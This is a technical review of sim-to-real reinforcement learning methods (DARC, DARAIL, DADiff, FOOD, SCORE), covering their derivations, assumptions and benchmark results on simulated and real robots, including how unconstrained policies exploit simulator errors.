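where $D$ is the discriminator's output. When the systems agree, $\rho = 1$ and the discriminator's terms cancel, leaving the task reward $r$. When the real system would never produce the transition, $\rho = 0$ and only the imitation reward $-\log D$ remains.

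DARAIL beat DARC in the "real" system in all eight comparisons in the table, and its return there usually came close to or exceeded DARC's return in the simulator. In other experiments, DARC sometimes did better. With gravity halved, the Ant's return was 2,058 under DARC and 990 under DARAIL. With the robot's density raised by half, it was 5,961 under DARC and 5,193 under DARAIL. The two methods performed similarly in the setting of the original DARC experiments, where the simulator was intact and the "real" joint was broken. The Ant's average returns under stronger gravity are identical to those reported for halved density, for DARC in both systems and for DARAIL, so at least one set is probably a copying error.

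The extra stage needs more real data and another network to train. On the three larger robots with a frozen joint, DARAIL used 50,000 real steps in all, while DARC used 20,000. DARC hardly improved when given 50,000, so the extra data do not explain DARAIL's advantage. In that comparison, however, the advantage on the Ant was small. DARAIL scored 4,752, with a standard deviation of 872, against 4,342 for DARC.

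The classifiers' errors also affect DARAIL, which uses the ratio itself instead of its logarithm. An error of 4.6 in the logarithm makes the ratio wrong by a factor of about 100. Guo and colleagues limited the ratio to between 0.01 and 100, and found that DARAIL was less sensitive to the choice of limits than a method that weights its training losses by the same ratio.

Their error bound assumes a maximum value for $\rho$ in place of DARC's assumption about $\pi^*$. But the proof also assumes that an ideal DARC policy can reproduce the best real trajectories in the simulator, and sets the corresponding error to zero. The policy cannot do this if those trajectories use a joint that never moves in the simulator, or pass through a real door that the simulator models as a wall. Imitation then gives the real system a more faithful copy of the second-best behaviour available in the simulator.

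### Later tests and replacements for the classifier

*ODRL* (2024), a benchmark for this kind of transfer, provides an independent comparison. Its developers gave each method a million steps in the original simulator and 100,000 in an altered one, and ran each method five times. No method did best on every task. DARC was one of only two that did comparatively well at manipulating objects with a robotic hand, but when friction was halved for the Ant, its policy did well in the original simulator and poorly in the altered one.

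Two of the benchmark's findings raise doubts about the whole approach. Training on simulated and real data together, with no penalty or filter, was often competitive. In mazes where the simulator and the real system differed only in the layout of the walls, no method achieved a meaningful return. A missing wall is the standard illustration of simulator exploitation, and DARC handles one in a small gridworld. The maze tasks are harder, though, because an Ant robot has to walk to the goal before it earns any reward, so the failure may be due as much to exploration as to transfer.

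Later research has mostly kept the goal of measuring mismatch but changed how to measure it or how to use the result. Some papers use fixed recordings instead of a live simulator. One of these, *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* (2025), also considers changes in dynamics after training. In *DADiff*, Chen, Satheesh and colleagues (2026) keep a live simulator but replace the classifiers with a diffusion model, a network that generates data by removing noise in many small steps. They train it only on real transitions. To score a simulated transition, they add known amounts of noise to its next state and have the model predict that noise from the noisy state, the original state and the action. If the real system would have reached a different state, the predictions are wrong, and the weighted sum of squared errors becomes the penalty.

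This gives a graded measure of mismatch even when both systems are deterministic, where an exact log ratio would be infinite. When the dynamics are random, however, even a perfect model of the real system cannot exactly separate the added noise in a state from natural variation, so the penalty stays positive where the simulator is exactly right. DARC's subtraction of two log odds does not have this bias when the classifiers are accurate. In tests with random disturbances to the actions, DADiff's return changed by less than 3% on the Hopper, a one-legged robot, but fell by 6% to 17% on the Walker.

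Across sixteen tasks with altered joints, limbs, friction or gravity, the penalty version of DADiff beat DARC and other reward-modifying methods on most, with an average improvement of 8.7%. But all the reward-modifying methods did badly on three tasks: a half-cheetah without thighs, a Hopper with a large head and a Hopper with altered friction. A second version, which uses the same score to discard the worst simulated transitions and leaves the other rewards unchanged, did well on those three. Chen and colleagues suggest that the policy learns what to avoid from low-reward transitions, and that the filter keeps more of them. The best penalty weight varied across tasks. On a half-cheetah with a damaged back thigh, weights of 0.5 and 5 did equally well, but a poor choice could reduce the return substantially.

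## Keeping a policy near trajectories recorded in the real system

DARC's correction depends only on the dynamics, so it doesn't penalise a policy for going anywhere the simulator is accurate. A stricter remedy is to record a few runs on the real system and penalise the policy for straying from them. *A Trust Region Approach for Few-Shot Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning* (Daoudi, Prieur and colleagues, 2023; revised 2024) introduced a method of this kind, called Few-shOt Off Dynamics (FOOD). Its main tool comes from imitation learning, in which an agent learns a task from recordings of another agent doing it.

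### From a few real runs to a new policy

FOOD works as follows:

1. Train a policy in the simulator on the task reward alone, until it stops improving.
2. Run that policy on the real system a few times, and record each state, action and next state.
3. Train a classifier to tell simulated transitions from recorded ones, and convert its output into an imitation reward, which is higher for simulated transitions that resemble the recordings.
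4. Continue training the policy in the simulator on the task reward and the imitation reward together, and keep updating the classifier as the policy changes.

After experts have checked that the new policy is safe to run, an engineer can repeat the last three steps with it. Daoudi and colleagues recorded real runs only once in their experiments.

During the final step, the algorithm learns two predictions for each state, one of future task reward and one of future imitation reward. From each it calculates an *advantage*, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average action in that state. The policy then changes to increase

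$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \mu^{\pi}_{\text{sim}}}\left[A_{\text{task}}(s,a) + \alpha\, A_{\text{imit}}(s,a)\right],$$

where $\alpha$ is the penalty weight. Because the imitation advantage covers future steps too, an action counts against the policy if it leads to unfamiliar states ten steps later, even when the immediate transition looks normal.

### How a classifier turns a divergence into a reward

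The conversion comes from *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016), whose algorithm is called GAIL. An expert and a learner act in the same system, and the learner receives recordings of the expert but no reward. The paper builds on an earlier theorem that, within one system, each possible state-action visitation distribution belongs to exactly one policy. A learner that reproduces the expert's visitation distribution therefore reproduces the expert's behaviour.

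FOOD applies GAIL to transitions from two different systems. Let $p(x)$ be the frequency of transition $x$ when the current policy runs in the simulator, and $q(x)$ its frequency in the real recordings. The classifier's output $D(x)$ is its estimate of the probability that $x$ is simulated, and training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\left[\log D(x)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\log(1-D(x))\right].$$

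Each transition contributes $p \log D + q \log(1-D)$ to this score, which is largest at $D = p/(p+q)$. Substituting that value gives

$$2\,\mathrm{JS}(p \,\|\, q) - \log 4.$$

The best classifier's score therefore measures the Jensen-Shannon divergence, up to a scale factor and an additive constant. *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration* (2019) gives the same result for state-action pairs, provided the classifier can represent any function. If the simulated and recorded transitions have the same distribution, the best classifier outputs one half for every transition.

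The policy's task is to make the classifier's score as low as possible. It can affect only the simulated transitions, so it receives the reward

$$r_{\text{imit}}(x) = -\log D(x) = \log\left(1 + \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\right).$$

The reward is 0 for a transition that never occurs in the recordings. It is $\log 2$, or 0.69, for a transition equally common in the recordings and the policy's trajectories, and $\log 10$, or 2.30, for one nine times as common in the recordings. If the policy repeats one recorded transition too often, $p$ rises and the reward falls, so the policy does best by reproducing the whole distribution. Training alternates between the classifier and the policy because every change in the policy makes the previous rewards out of date.

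The ratio inside this reward has two factors:

$$\frac{q(s,a,s')}{p(s,a,s')} = \frac{\mu^{\text{old}}_{\text{real}}(s,a)}{\mu^{\pi}_{\text{sim}}(s,a)} \times \frac{P_{\text{real}}(s' \mid s,a)}{P_{\text{sim}}(s' \mid s,a)}.$$

Here "old" marks the policy that made the recordings. DARC trains its state-action classifier to remove the visitation factor, which leaves only the difference in dynamics. FOOD keeps both factors, so a transition can receive little imitation reward simply because the old policy rarely visited that state, even if the simulator is perfect there. But the imitation reward can still rank policies when the simulator is equally wrong about all of them, as with the wind in the archery example, whereas DARC's penalty cannot.

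Five recorded runs are a very small sample of $q$. Ho and Ermon point out that exact matching would prevent a policy from visiting any state-action pair absent from the recordings, "simply due to lack of data". In a continuous system, a simulated transition will almost never repeat a recorded one exactly. FOOD still works because a neural network gives similar outputs for similar inputs, so a transition close to a recorded one earns some reward. How close it must be depends on the network and how long it trains. Daoudi and colleagues used small networks with two hidden layers and found that network size made little difference.

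### A misplaced minus sign

The revised paper's training objective subtracts the imitation advantage, where the objective above adds it, but the minus sign is almost certainly a misprint. It contradicts the paper's preceding equation, in which maximising the total imitation reward is the same as minimising the divergence. The reward is defined as $-\log D$, which is higher for transitions that look real, so subtracting it would drive the policy away from the recordings. The 2023 version adds the term, and in the experiments a large weight made policies copy the recorded runs, as a plus sign would.

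Sign errors are easy to make here because two conventions exist for labelling the classifier's data. Ho and Ermon label the learner's data 1 and minimise $\log D$ as a cost. The open-source library `imitation` labels the expert's data 1, so its cost is $\log(1-D)$ and its reward is $-\log(1-D)$. Both conventions reward resemblance to the recordings, but combining the labels of one with the formula of the other would reward the learner for differing from them.

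### The gap between the theory and the method

The lower bound on real return compares one policy's behaviour in two systems. To avoid fresh real runs after every update, FOOD compares the new policy's behaviour in the simulator with the old policy's behaviour in the real system. The triangle inequality connects the two comparisons:

$$\mathrm{TV}(\nu^{\pi}_{\text{sim}}, \nu^{\pi}_{\text{real}}) \;\le\; \mathrm{TV}(\nu^{\pi}_{\text{sim}}, \nu^{\text{old}}_{\text{real}}) + \mathrm{TV}(\nu^{\text{old}}_{\text{real}}, \nu^{\pi}_{\text{real}}).$$

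FOOD reduces a version of the distance between the new policy's simulated runs and the recordings. Its objective does not include the distance between what the old and new policies do in the real system.

That omission is harmless if the simulated runs match the recordings exactly. If the transition frequencies match, both policies choose the same actions with the same probabilities in every state they visit, so they would also behave identically in the real system. An approximate match guarantees much less, because a slight difference in actions can take the two policies to different states. If the distance from the recordings is $\varepsilon$, the omitted distance is only guaranteed to be at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.005$, that limit is 1, which is the largest possible distance.

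FOOD's penalty also discourages improvements that would work in reality. Suppose the building has a side corridor that earns 8. The simulator models it correctly, but the robot takes the detour in every recording. With total variation as the divergence, the three routes compare as follows.

| Route | Simulated return | Real return | Distance between its own simulated and real runs | Distance from the recorded detour |
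|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Side corridor | 8 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Shortcut | 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A penalty on the difference between a policy's own simulated and real runs would select the side corridor at any weight above 2. FOOD's penalty would never select it, because the side corridor and the shortcut are equally far from the recordings and the shortcut, with its higher simulated return, always scores higher. With FOOD's penalty, training chooses the shortcut at weights below 3 and returns to the detour at weights above 3.

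The recordings can also be useless. They are made by a policy trained only in the simulator, and in the original building such a policy always takes the shortcut, so all its real runs would end at the barrier. Discarding those runs would leave nothing to imitate. Keeping them would not help, because the simulator cannot reproduce a collision with a barrier it lacks, and both the shortcut and the detour would be as far from the recordings as possible. FOOD therefore needs an initial policy that sometimes does reasonably well in reality. Daoudi and colleagues observe that policies trained only in the simulator often behave erratically on the second system, which they welcome because some of the runs are useful.

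Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) make a related criticism in *MOBODY* of methods that learn from fixed recordings of both systems. These methods either filter the simulated transitions or adjust their rewards, but both approaches are limited by the few real transitions available. The resulting policy cannot explore what the real system can do beyond the recorded data. Other researchers still consider staying close to real data worth this restriction. *Localized Dynamics-Aware Domain Adaption for Off-Dynamics Offline Reinforcement Learning* discards simulated transitions in regions where the dynamics differ, then adds a term that keeps the policy consistent with the real dataset.

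### Eight tests with altered simulators

Daoudi and colleagues tested FOOD on eight tasks, none of which used a physical robot. Each task had one simulator for training and an altered one in place of the real system. The altered systems included a pendulum under stronger gravity, a half-cheetah with a heavier body or more foot friction, and several simulated robots with disabled joints.

They first trained a policy in the original simulator until it stopped improving, then recorded five trajectories in the altered one. Before training FOOD, DARC or a method that learns from the recordings alone, they removed any trajectories that went badly. Someone therefore had to judge which runs were good, and that judgment gives these methods information that the recorded transitions do not contain.

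To compare tasks with different rewards, they rescaled each method's return on the altered system:

$$\text{score} = \frac{J_{\text{real}}(\text{method}) - J_{\text{real}}(\text{simulator only})}{J_{\text{real}}(\text{direct training}) - J_{\text{real}}(\text{simulator only})}.$$

A score of 0 means the method did no better than a policy trained on simulated reward alone, and a score of 1 means it did as well as a policy trained to convergence directly in the altered system with no limit on data.

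One task used Minitaur, a small four-legged robot, and a simplified motor model. The training simulator assumes that a motor's torque is proportional to its current. The altered simulator uses a more accurate, nonlinear relation, which other researchers had developed to transfer gaits to a real Minitaur, so this task is probably the closest of the eight to a test on hardware. The policy trained on the simplified motors earned 8.9 in the altered simulator, and direct training there earned 27.1. FOOD with a penalty on transitions earned 17.9, for a score of

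$$\frac{17.9 - 8.9}{27.1 - 8.9} = 0.49.$$

FOOD thus recovered about half of the lost return. Daoudi and colleagues say that the unpenalised policy exploits the linear motor model. The direct training result supports this explanation, because training directly amounts to correcting the motor model and retraining, and it produced a policy that earned three times the unpenalised policy's return.

The next table gives the scores on all eight tasks, calculated from average returns over four training runs per method. FOOD appears in three versions, which penalise differences in the visitation of states, state-action pairs or transitions. "Action noise" means training in the simulator with random disturbances added to the policy's actions, without real data.

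| Task | FOOD, states | FOOD, pairs | FOOD, transitions | Action noise | DARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, stronger gravity | 0.95 | −0.17 | −0.23 | −0.22 | −0.99 |
| Half-cheetah, broken joint | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Half-cheetah, heavier | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| Half-cheetah, more friction | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Minitaur, broken joint | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
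| Minitaur, simplified motors | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.49 | −0.14 | −0.31 |
| Ant, broken joint | 0.03 | 0.62 | 0.65 | −2.25 | −0.47 |
| Ant, broken leg | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.10 |

FOOD has a median score of 0.40 with transitions, 0.37 with pairs and 0.29 with states, compared with about 0.10 for action noise and 0.06 for DARC. Conservative Q-Learning, which learns only from the recordings and lowers its value estimates for actions that do not appear in them, has a median of −0.32. This shows that five trajectories contain too little information to replace the simulator, although they can help guide training inside it.

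FOOD with transitions scored higher than DARC on every task, but the test conditions put DARC at a disadvantage. DARC had matched direct training on a half-cheetah with a broken joint when it could keep collecting real transitions with its current policy. Here it received only five trajectories from an older policy and scored 0.19. Removing the bad runs may also have removed the data most useful to its classifiers, because a recorded fall shows which simulated recoveries are impossible and a recorded collision reveals a barrier. Daoudi and colleagues did not report a comparison that would separate these effects from the difference between the two penalties.

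The results fit the earlier finding that DARC has trouble when small errors affect the whole system. DARC did worse than the unpenalised policy on the pendulum and on the Minitaur with simplified motors, where the mismatch affects nearly every step. FOOD's imitation reward can still distinguish between policies on such tasks, but only its state version helped on the pendulum.

### Where action noise did better

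Action noise beat FOOD on two of the half-cheetah tasks. With the heavier body, it earned 7,443 on average, compared with 4,876 for the best version of FOOD. With more friction, it earned 6,277 against 3,890. Action noise used no real data, which makes these losses more serious for FOOD, since it uses real data to guide training.

One likely reason is that the recordings were too far from a good solution. On the heavier half-cheetah, the policy trained only in the simulator scored 3,797, compared with 11,233 for direct training. Even with the worst runs removed, the recordings probably showed gaits much slower than the robot could achieve. The imitation reward pulls the policy towards those gaits, whereas action noise lets it find a different gait that tolerates disturbances.

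On the Ant with a broken joint, however, the recorded policy was already good, earning 5,519 when direct training earned only 6,535. FOOD with transitions improved it to 6,179, while training with action noise reduced it to 3,231. The benefit of staying near the recordings seems to depend on how good the recorded behaviour is, although results from eight tasks with different robots and mismatches don't show that this is the cause.

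Action noise was also unpredictable, and lowered the return on the pendulum, the Minitaur with simplified motors and the Ant with a broken joint. FOOD with transitions did worse than the unpenalised policy on only one task, and its return varied less between training runs. An engineer who can't test several methods on the real system may prefer that consistency to a higher return on some tasks.

### States, pairs or transitions

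The return bound uses transition visitation, so the transition version of FOOD matches the theory most closely. Comparing less detailed distributions, such as those over states alone, can miss harmful differences. Suppose the real floor pulls a robot 10 centimetres to the left for every metre it travels, and the simulated floor does not. The recorded robot steered straight and drifted left. In the simulator, a new policy could reproduce those states by steering left, and a comparison of states alone would reward it for doing so. On the real floor, the pull would add to the steering, and the robot would drift about 20 centimetres per metre.

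DARAIL, the two-stage method of Guo and colleagues, also compares states without actions. But it looks for actions that reproduce a simulated path on the real floor, so its policy would steer right to cancel the pull.

Comparing state-action pairs avoids the false steering correction, because the recordings include the command to go straight. But it does not detect the barrier in the building, so if the recorded robot took the shortcut half the time, the new policy would earn imitation reward for doing the same. This is another reason to remove bad runs before training.

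The experiments only partly support this reasoning. On the pendulum, the state version scored −485, close to direct training's −406, while the transition version scored −2,327, worse than the unpenalised policy's −1,964. Daoudi and colleagues suggest that comparing states leaves the policy more freedom to choose better actions. This is plausible when gravity is stronger, because the same torque then produces a different motion in each system, and a policy that must match torques as well as positions may be unable to reach the upright position.

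The pendulum result, however, does not prove that the penalty itself did harm. The candidate penalty weights on this task included zero, so if the search picked the weight with the best real return, the transition version could not have done worse than further training without a penalty. The gap from −1,964 may therefore reflect the further training or ordinary variation between runs. The result does show that no tested weight made the transition version useful on this task.

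On the other seven tasks, the choice between pairs and transitions made little difference. The paper also reports somewhat different returns for the transition version in a separate comparison of imitation algorithms. Its return there was 3,289 with more friction, compared with 3,852 in the main results, and 2,977 with the broken leg, compared with 2,733. Its median score calculated from the returns in that comparison is 0.36, slightly below the pair version's. The experiments therefore give no firm reason to prefer either version. Daoudi and colleagues suggest that matching pairs may already account implicitly for much of the difference in dynamics, since a policy that meets different next states will soon visit different pairs.

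### Other ways to imitate

FOOD can use any imitation algorithm that minimises a divergence between visitation distributions. Besides GAIL, Daoudi and colleagues tried Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning (AIRL), which minimises KL divergence, and Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning (PWIL), which minimises Wasserstein distance.

With an ideal classifier, one can obtain a KL penalty by replacing $-\log D$ with the log odds that a transition is recorded:

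$$\log \frac{1-D(x)}{D(x)} = \log \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}.$$

The log-odds reward averages $-\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$ over simulated transitions. For a transition a thousand times rarer in the recordings than in the simulator, this reward is −6.9, whereas GAIL's is about 0.001. The log-odds reward can therefore penalise a single unfamiliar transition much more heavily, but classifier errors also affect it more.

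GAIL gave the best average return on every task but one of the eight, the half-cheetah with more friction, where PWIL with transitions did best and earned 4,227. On the Minitaur with simplified motors, AIRL with pairs earned 7.5, less than the unpenalised policy, while GAIL with pairs earned 17. PWIL did badly on the Ant with a broken joint, earning between 3,182 and 3,725 while the unpenalised policy earned 5,519.

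On the pendulum, all three versions of PWIL earned more on average than the unpenalised policy, with averages between −948 and −980, but their results varied widely between runs. A policy can reduce the Wasserstein distance by getting closer to a recorded transition without matching it, which might have helped where exact matches were impossible.

These results are only weak evidence that Jensen-Shannon divergence is a better penalty than Wasserstein distance. Daoudi and colleagues used an existing implementation of GAIL that its developer had optimised for PPO, but they wrote PWIL from scratch and could not rule out an error in their code. PWIL's inventors had also designed it around an algorithm other than PPO. An engineer can still reasonably start with GAIL.

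### Choosing the penalty weight

Daoudi and colleagues tried penalty weights of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 on the seven tasks that used PPO. If the weight is too small, the policy follows the simulated reward and behaves much like the unpenalised one. This happened at a weight of 0.5 on the half-cheetah with a broken joint.

A very large weight can produce nearly the same behaviour as the unpenalised policy, because the policy then does little except reproduce recordings that the unpenalised policy made. It can also perform worse, because a strong imitation reward may prevent the policy from learning properly. On the Minitaur with simplified motors, a weight of 5 reduced the return below that of the unpenalised policy. FOOD improves on its starting point only at intermediate weights, where the policy follows real behaviour closely enough to avoid the simulator's errors but still changes it to earn more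 reward.

Daoudi and colleagues argue that an engineer can detect an excessive weight without any real tests, because such a weight also lowers the return in the simulator. This works for a weight that ruins the policy completely. It helps less in choosing between moderate weights, because a penalty that prevents exploitation also lowers the simulated return. In the building, the intended move from the shortcut to the detour reduces the simulated return from 10 to 7.

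For each task, Daoudi and colleagues searched over the candidate weights and reported the best one. They did not train on evaluations from the altered system, but finding the weight that works best on that system requires running policies on it. An engineer with only five real trajectories, all from an older policy, could not reliably make the same choice. Daoudi and colleagues acknowledge that no accurate method exists for selecting the weight for complex systems under these conditions.

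Searching over the weights also inflates the best score, for the same reason that the optimiser's curse inflates the best simulated return. On the half-cheetah with more friction, the pair version's return had a standard deviation of 1,495 across training runs. If all four weights were equally good and equally variable, the highest of their four-run averages would overstate the true return by about 770. That equals 0.10 on the rescaled measure, a third of the pair version's reported score on this task.

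The comparison between methods is more reliable than the scores themselves, because the competing methods' settings were also tuned for each task. Daoudi and colleagues tried four noise levels for DARC's classifiers and four for action noise. DARC's best setting followed no clear pattern. A classifier noise of 0.1 was best for the half-cheetah and the Ant with broken joints, but on two other tasks it did worse than no correction. FOOD was easier to tune. On all seven PPO tasks, penalty weights of 1 and 2 both improved on the unpenalised policy, which supports the recommendation to start near 1. An engineer who used a weight near 1 for every task could expect some improvement on similar tasks, but probably less than the published scores suggest.

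## Staying within the range of real behaviour instead of copying it

FOOD's imitation reward discourages behaviour that is rare in the recordings, even if it is excellent. A looser rule lets the policy do anything that the recorded behaviour includes, however rarely, and forbids the rest. Researchers call this a support constraint because it keeps the policy within the support of the recorded behaviour.

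### Rare behaviour and absent behaviour

Suppose we record a person operating a robot hand to pick up a cup 100 times. Ninety of the pick-ups are slow successes worth 7, and ten are fast successes worth 9. The recordings never show the hand flinging the cup, which would earn 10 in the simulator and 0 in reality. The best policy in reality always uses the fast pick-up. It stays within the support of the recordings, yet its total variation from them is 0.9 and its KL divergence from them is 2.3. The KL divergence in the other direction is infinite, because this policy never uses the slow pick-up.

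If the objective is return minus $\alpha$ times the KL divergence from the recordings, the best policy multiplies each behaviour's recorded probability by $\exp(\text{return}/\alpha)$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. It picks the fast behaviour 14% of the time at $\alpha = 5$ and 45% of the time at $\alpha = 1$, whereas a support constraint would allow a policy to pick it 100% of the time.

A very small weight can fail when the model of the recorded behaviour is inexact, as any model learned from 100 examples will be. With an exact model, a weight of 0.2 makes the policy fast more than 99% of the time, and flinging still has an infinite penalty. But if the learned model gives flinging a one-in-a-million chance, then at a weight of 0.05 the policy flings the cup almost every time. A support constraint has the same weakness, because it allows any behaviour to which the model gives a probability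 above zero.

*ReFORM* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2026) proves that any finite limit on KL keeps a policy's actions within the support, but that a policy can stay within the support and still have an arbitrarily large KL. It also proves that a limit on Wasserstein distance does not enforce the support, however tight it is, because moving a little probability just past the edge barely changes the distance. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes both as penalties that do not directly guarantee staying in the support. For KL, that is true of a penalty that uses an estimated divergence, but not of an exact finite limit.

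### How SCORE works

In June 2026, Yu, Huey and colleagues (2026), in *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience*, applied a support constraint to robots trained in simulation. Their method, Support-Constrained Off-Domain Reinforcement (SCORE), has five steps:

1. A person operates the real robot by hand-tracking and records 90 to 170 demonstrations of a task.
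2. A neural network, the base policy, learns to generate actions like the recorded ones.
3. The researchers scan the scene and its objects into a simulator, then vary the objects' size, mass, friction and position during training.
4. They freeze the base policy. Reinforcement learning in the simulator trains a small second network, the steering policy, which chooses the base policy's random input.
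5. Both networks run together on the real robot, with no further training.

The base policy uses flow matching, a way of turning random noise into realistic data. In training, the network receives a blend of random noise and a recorded action, and learns the direction from the noise to the action. To act, it starts from a noise vector $z$ and follows the learned directions in five steps. The observation $o$ and the noise $z$ together determine the action, $a = \pi_{\text{base}}(o, z)$, so for a given observation, choosing $z$ means choosing the action. In the cup example, about a tenth of random draws of $z$ lead to a fast pick-up, and the steering policy can learn to always choose one of those.

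Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues (2025) introduced this kind of steering in *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning*. They treat the frozen policy as part of the environment, so an ordinary learning algorithm can use $z$ as its action. They trained the steering policy partly on physical robots, where about 40 episodes raised success at putting a cube in a bowl from 2 in 10 to 9 in 10. Yu and colleagues moved that training into a simulator.

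SCORE has a hard version, which chooses only $z$, and a soft version, which also adds a small correction $a_r$ to the result:

$$a = \pi_{\text{base}}(o, z) + a_r.$$

The soft version uses a method from *RFS* by Su, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026). They argue that a policy has to choose $z$ to switch between strategies and add a correction to make fine adjustments that the demonstrations lack. The correction takes the policy slightly outside the support, but Yu and colleagues assume that actions very close to demonstrated ones are also possible in reality, because people seldom operate a robot near its limits.

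### Eight tasks with a robot hand

Unlike most of the experiments described so far, the tests used hardware, a 16-joint hand on a seven-joint arm. Yu and colleagues compared SCORE with the base policy and three other ways of improving it in simulation:

- FPO retrains the base policy's action-generating network on simulated reward, with no constraint.
- RialTo penalises departures from demonstrated actions. Torne, Simeonov and colleagues (2024), in *Reconciling Reality through Simulation*, introduced it as a way to make policies learned from about 15 demonstrations more robust.
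- A residual policy adds a bounded correction to the base policy's action and leaves $z$ random.

The table gives the percentage of real trials that succeeded.

| Task | Trials | Base | FPO | RialTo | Residual | SCORE, hard | SCORE, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a bottle | 24 | 92 | 50 | 58 | 88 | 100 | 100 |
| Grasp a cup | 15 | 47 | 0 | 53 | 93 | 87 | 100 |
| Pinch a cube | 20 | 30 | 35 | 60 | 80 | 75 | 100 |
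| Screw in a light bulb | 8 | 50 | 38 | 0 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Place a plate in a rack | 20 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 45 | 65 | 90 |
| Pick up a credit card | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Pour a ball into a cup | 9 | 11 | 0 | 33 | 0 | 67 | 89 |
| Push a ball into a goal | 15 | 13 | 20 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Average | | 37.8 | 17.8 | 26.9 | 59.5 | 79.2 | 89.9 |

With 8 to 24 trials per task, individual percentages are imprecise, but both versions of SCORE beat the base policy on all eight tasks. The soft version also finished tasks in 36.8% fewer steps on average, which suggests that it chose the faster behaviours in the demonstrations.

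FPO shows what can happen without a constraint. On the ball-pushing task, its policy learned to strike the table hard with the hand and trap the ball, which worked in simulation because the simulator modelled the contact wrongly. The policy succeeded in 91% of simulated trials but only 20% of real ones. SCORE's soft version succeeded in 50% of simulated trials and 60% of real ones, so the simulator ranked the two policies in the wrong order. The evidence that the contact error caused this reversal comes from watching the behaviour, because Yu and colleagues did not correct the contact model and retrain. With the light bulb, FPO twisted so forcefully that it pulled the stand off the table.

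FPO's low average partly reflects failure to learn, not just exploits, because it never succeeded at the plate or pouring tasks in simulation either.

### Penalties and small corrections

Yu and colleagues tried five penalty weights for RialTo on the cube task. At a weight of 10, the policy collapsed even in simulation. At 100, it learned a dangerous strategy far from the demonstrations. At 100,000, it stayed so close to the demonstrations that it kept the base policy's faults. The best weight, 10,000, gave 60% success on the real robot, compared with 30% for the base policy and 100% for SCORE.

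The type of constraint is not the only difference in this comparison. RialTo first trains a policy that knows the exact position of every object, then trains another to copy it using only camera and joint data. Errors in that copying could also lower real-world success. RialTo's penalty, as implemented here, is the squared difference between the policy's average action and the demonstrated one. When people demonstrate two distinct ways of doing a task, this penalty pulls the policy towards a compromise that nobody demonstrated. The published settings also list a single weight of 10,000 for RialTo, although the best weight may differ between tasks.

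Yu and colleagues ran a fairer test by adding a penalty to FPO, which starts from the same base policy as SCORE and needs no copying stage. They tried 14 positive weights. Large weights prevented improvement, small ones gave results like those with no penalty, and none gave a better balance between simulated improvement and real success. They did not publish the results for each weight, but their description matches the pattern in RialTo.

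The residual policy is the cleanest comparison because it differs from SCORE's soft version only in that it doesn't choose $z$. It averaged 59.5%, the best of the alternatives, and finished tasks 19.0% faster than the base policy. It matched SCORE on the credit card, where a small adjustment to the base policy's motion was apparently enough. But it never succeeded at pouring, and it did no better than the base policy with the light bulb.

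A one-dimensional example, adapted from a proof by Yu and colleagues, shows why. Suppose the base policy draws its action from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and only actions above 2 succeed. It then succeeds 2.3% of the time. A correction of at most 0.5 can raise actions that fall between 1.5 and 2 past the threshold, which increases the success rate to 6.7%. With steering, the policy can produce an action above 2 every time.

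### Whether the simulator ranks supported policies correctly

Staying within the support helps only if we can use the simulator to identify the best policy there. Yu and colleagues call a state-action pair realisable if some policy can reach it in the real system, and a simulated policy realisable if it visits only such pairs. They assume that a realisable policy stays realisable if it changes how often it takes each of its actions, and that all realisable policies rank in the same order by return in the simulator and in reality. Under these assumptions, the supported policy with the highest simulated return also has the highest real return of any supported policy.

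The argument depends mostly on the ranking assumption. In the building with the missing barrier, a real robot can choose the shortcut at the start, and it can reach the goal by the detour. Both state-action pairs are therefore realisable, and so is the policy that always takes the shortcut, even though its simulated trajectory is impossible. Only the ranking assumption rules this case out, by excluding any such reversal. Some reversals are almost unavoidable among policies that vary continuously, so the practical question is whether they are large enough to matter.

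The results on the eight tasks allow a rough test of whether policies rank the same way in simulation and on the real robot. Four of the policies should be realisable if corrections stay small: the base policy, the residual policy and the two versions of SCORE. Comparing each pair on each task gives 48 comparisons. The same policy does better in simulation and on the real robot in 35, the real results are tied in 7, and the order is reversed in 6. Five of the reversals depend on a single real trial. In the sixth, on the cube task, SCORE's hard version had a higher success rate than the soft version in simulation (97.6% to 96.6%), but it succeeded in 15 of 20 real trials while the soft version succeeded in all 20.

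The assumption held approximately for these policies, but the test was lenient because 16 of the agreements came from comparing SCORE with a base policy that almost never succeeded in simulation. The simulator was also much less useful for finer choices. The hard and soft versions averaged 76.1% and 76.2% in simulation but differed by more than ten points in reality.

Excluding FPO from the test is also somewhat circular. FPO's ball-striking policy is a clear counterexample if it is realisable, and Yu and colleagues measure realisability only by the robot's behaviour and the policy's failure to transfer.

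The simulator's predicted success rates were far off even when its rankings were right. The base policy succeeded in 1.8% of simulated trials and 37.8% of real ones. Yu and colleagues attribute this gap to the simulator varying starting positions and physical properties more widely than the real tests did.

### Where the support ends

The normal distribution in the example gives some probability to every interval of numbers. Its support therefore includes an action of 50 as well as an action of 2, and a support constraint would not rule out any action.

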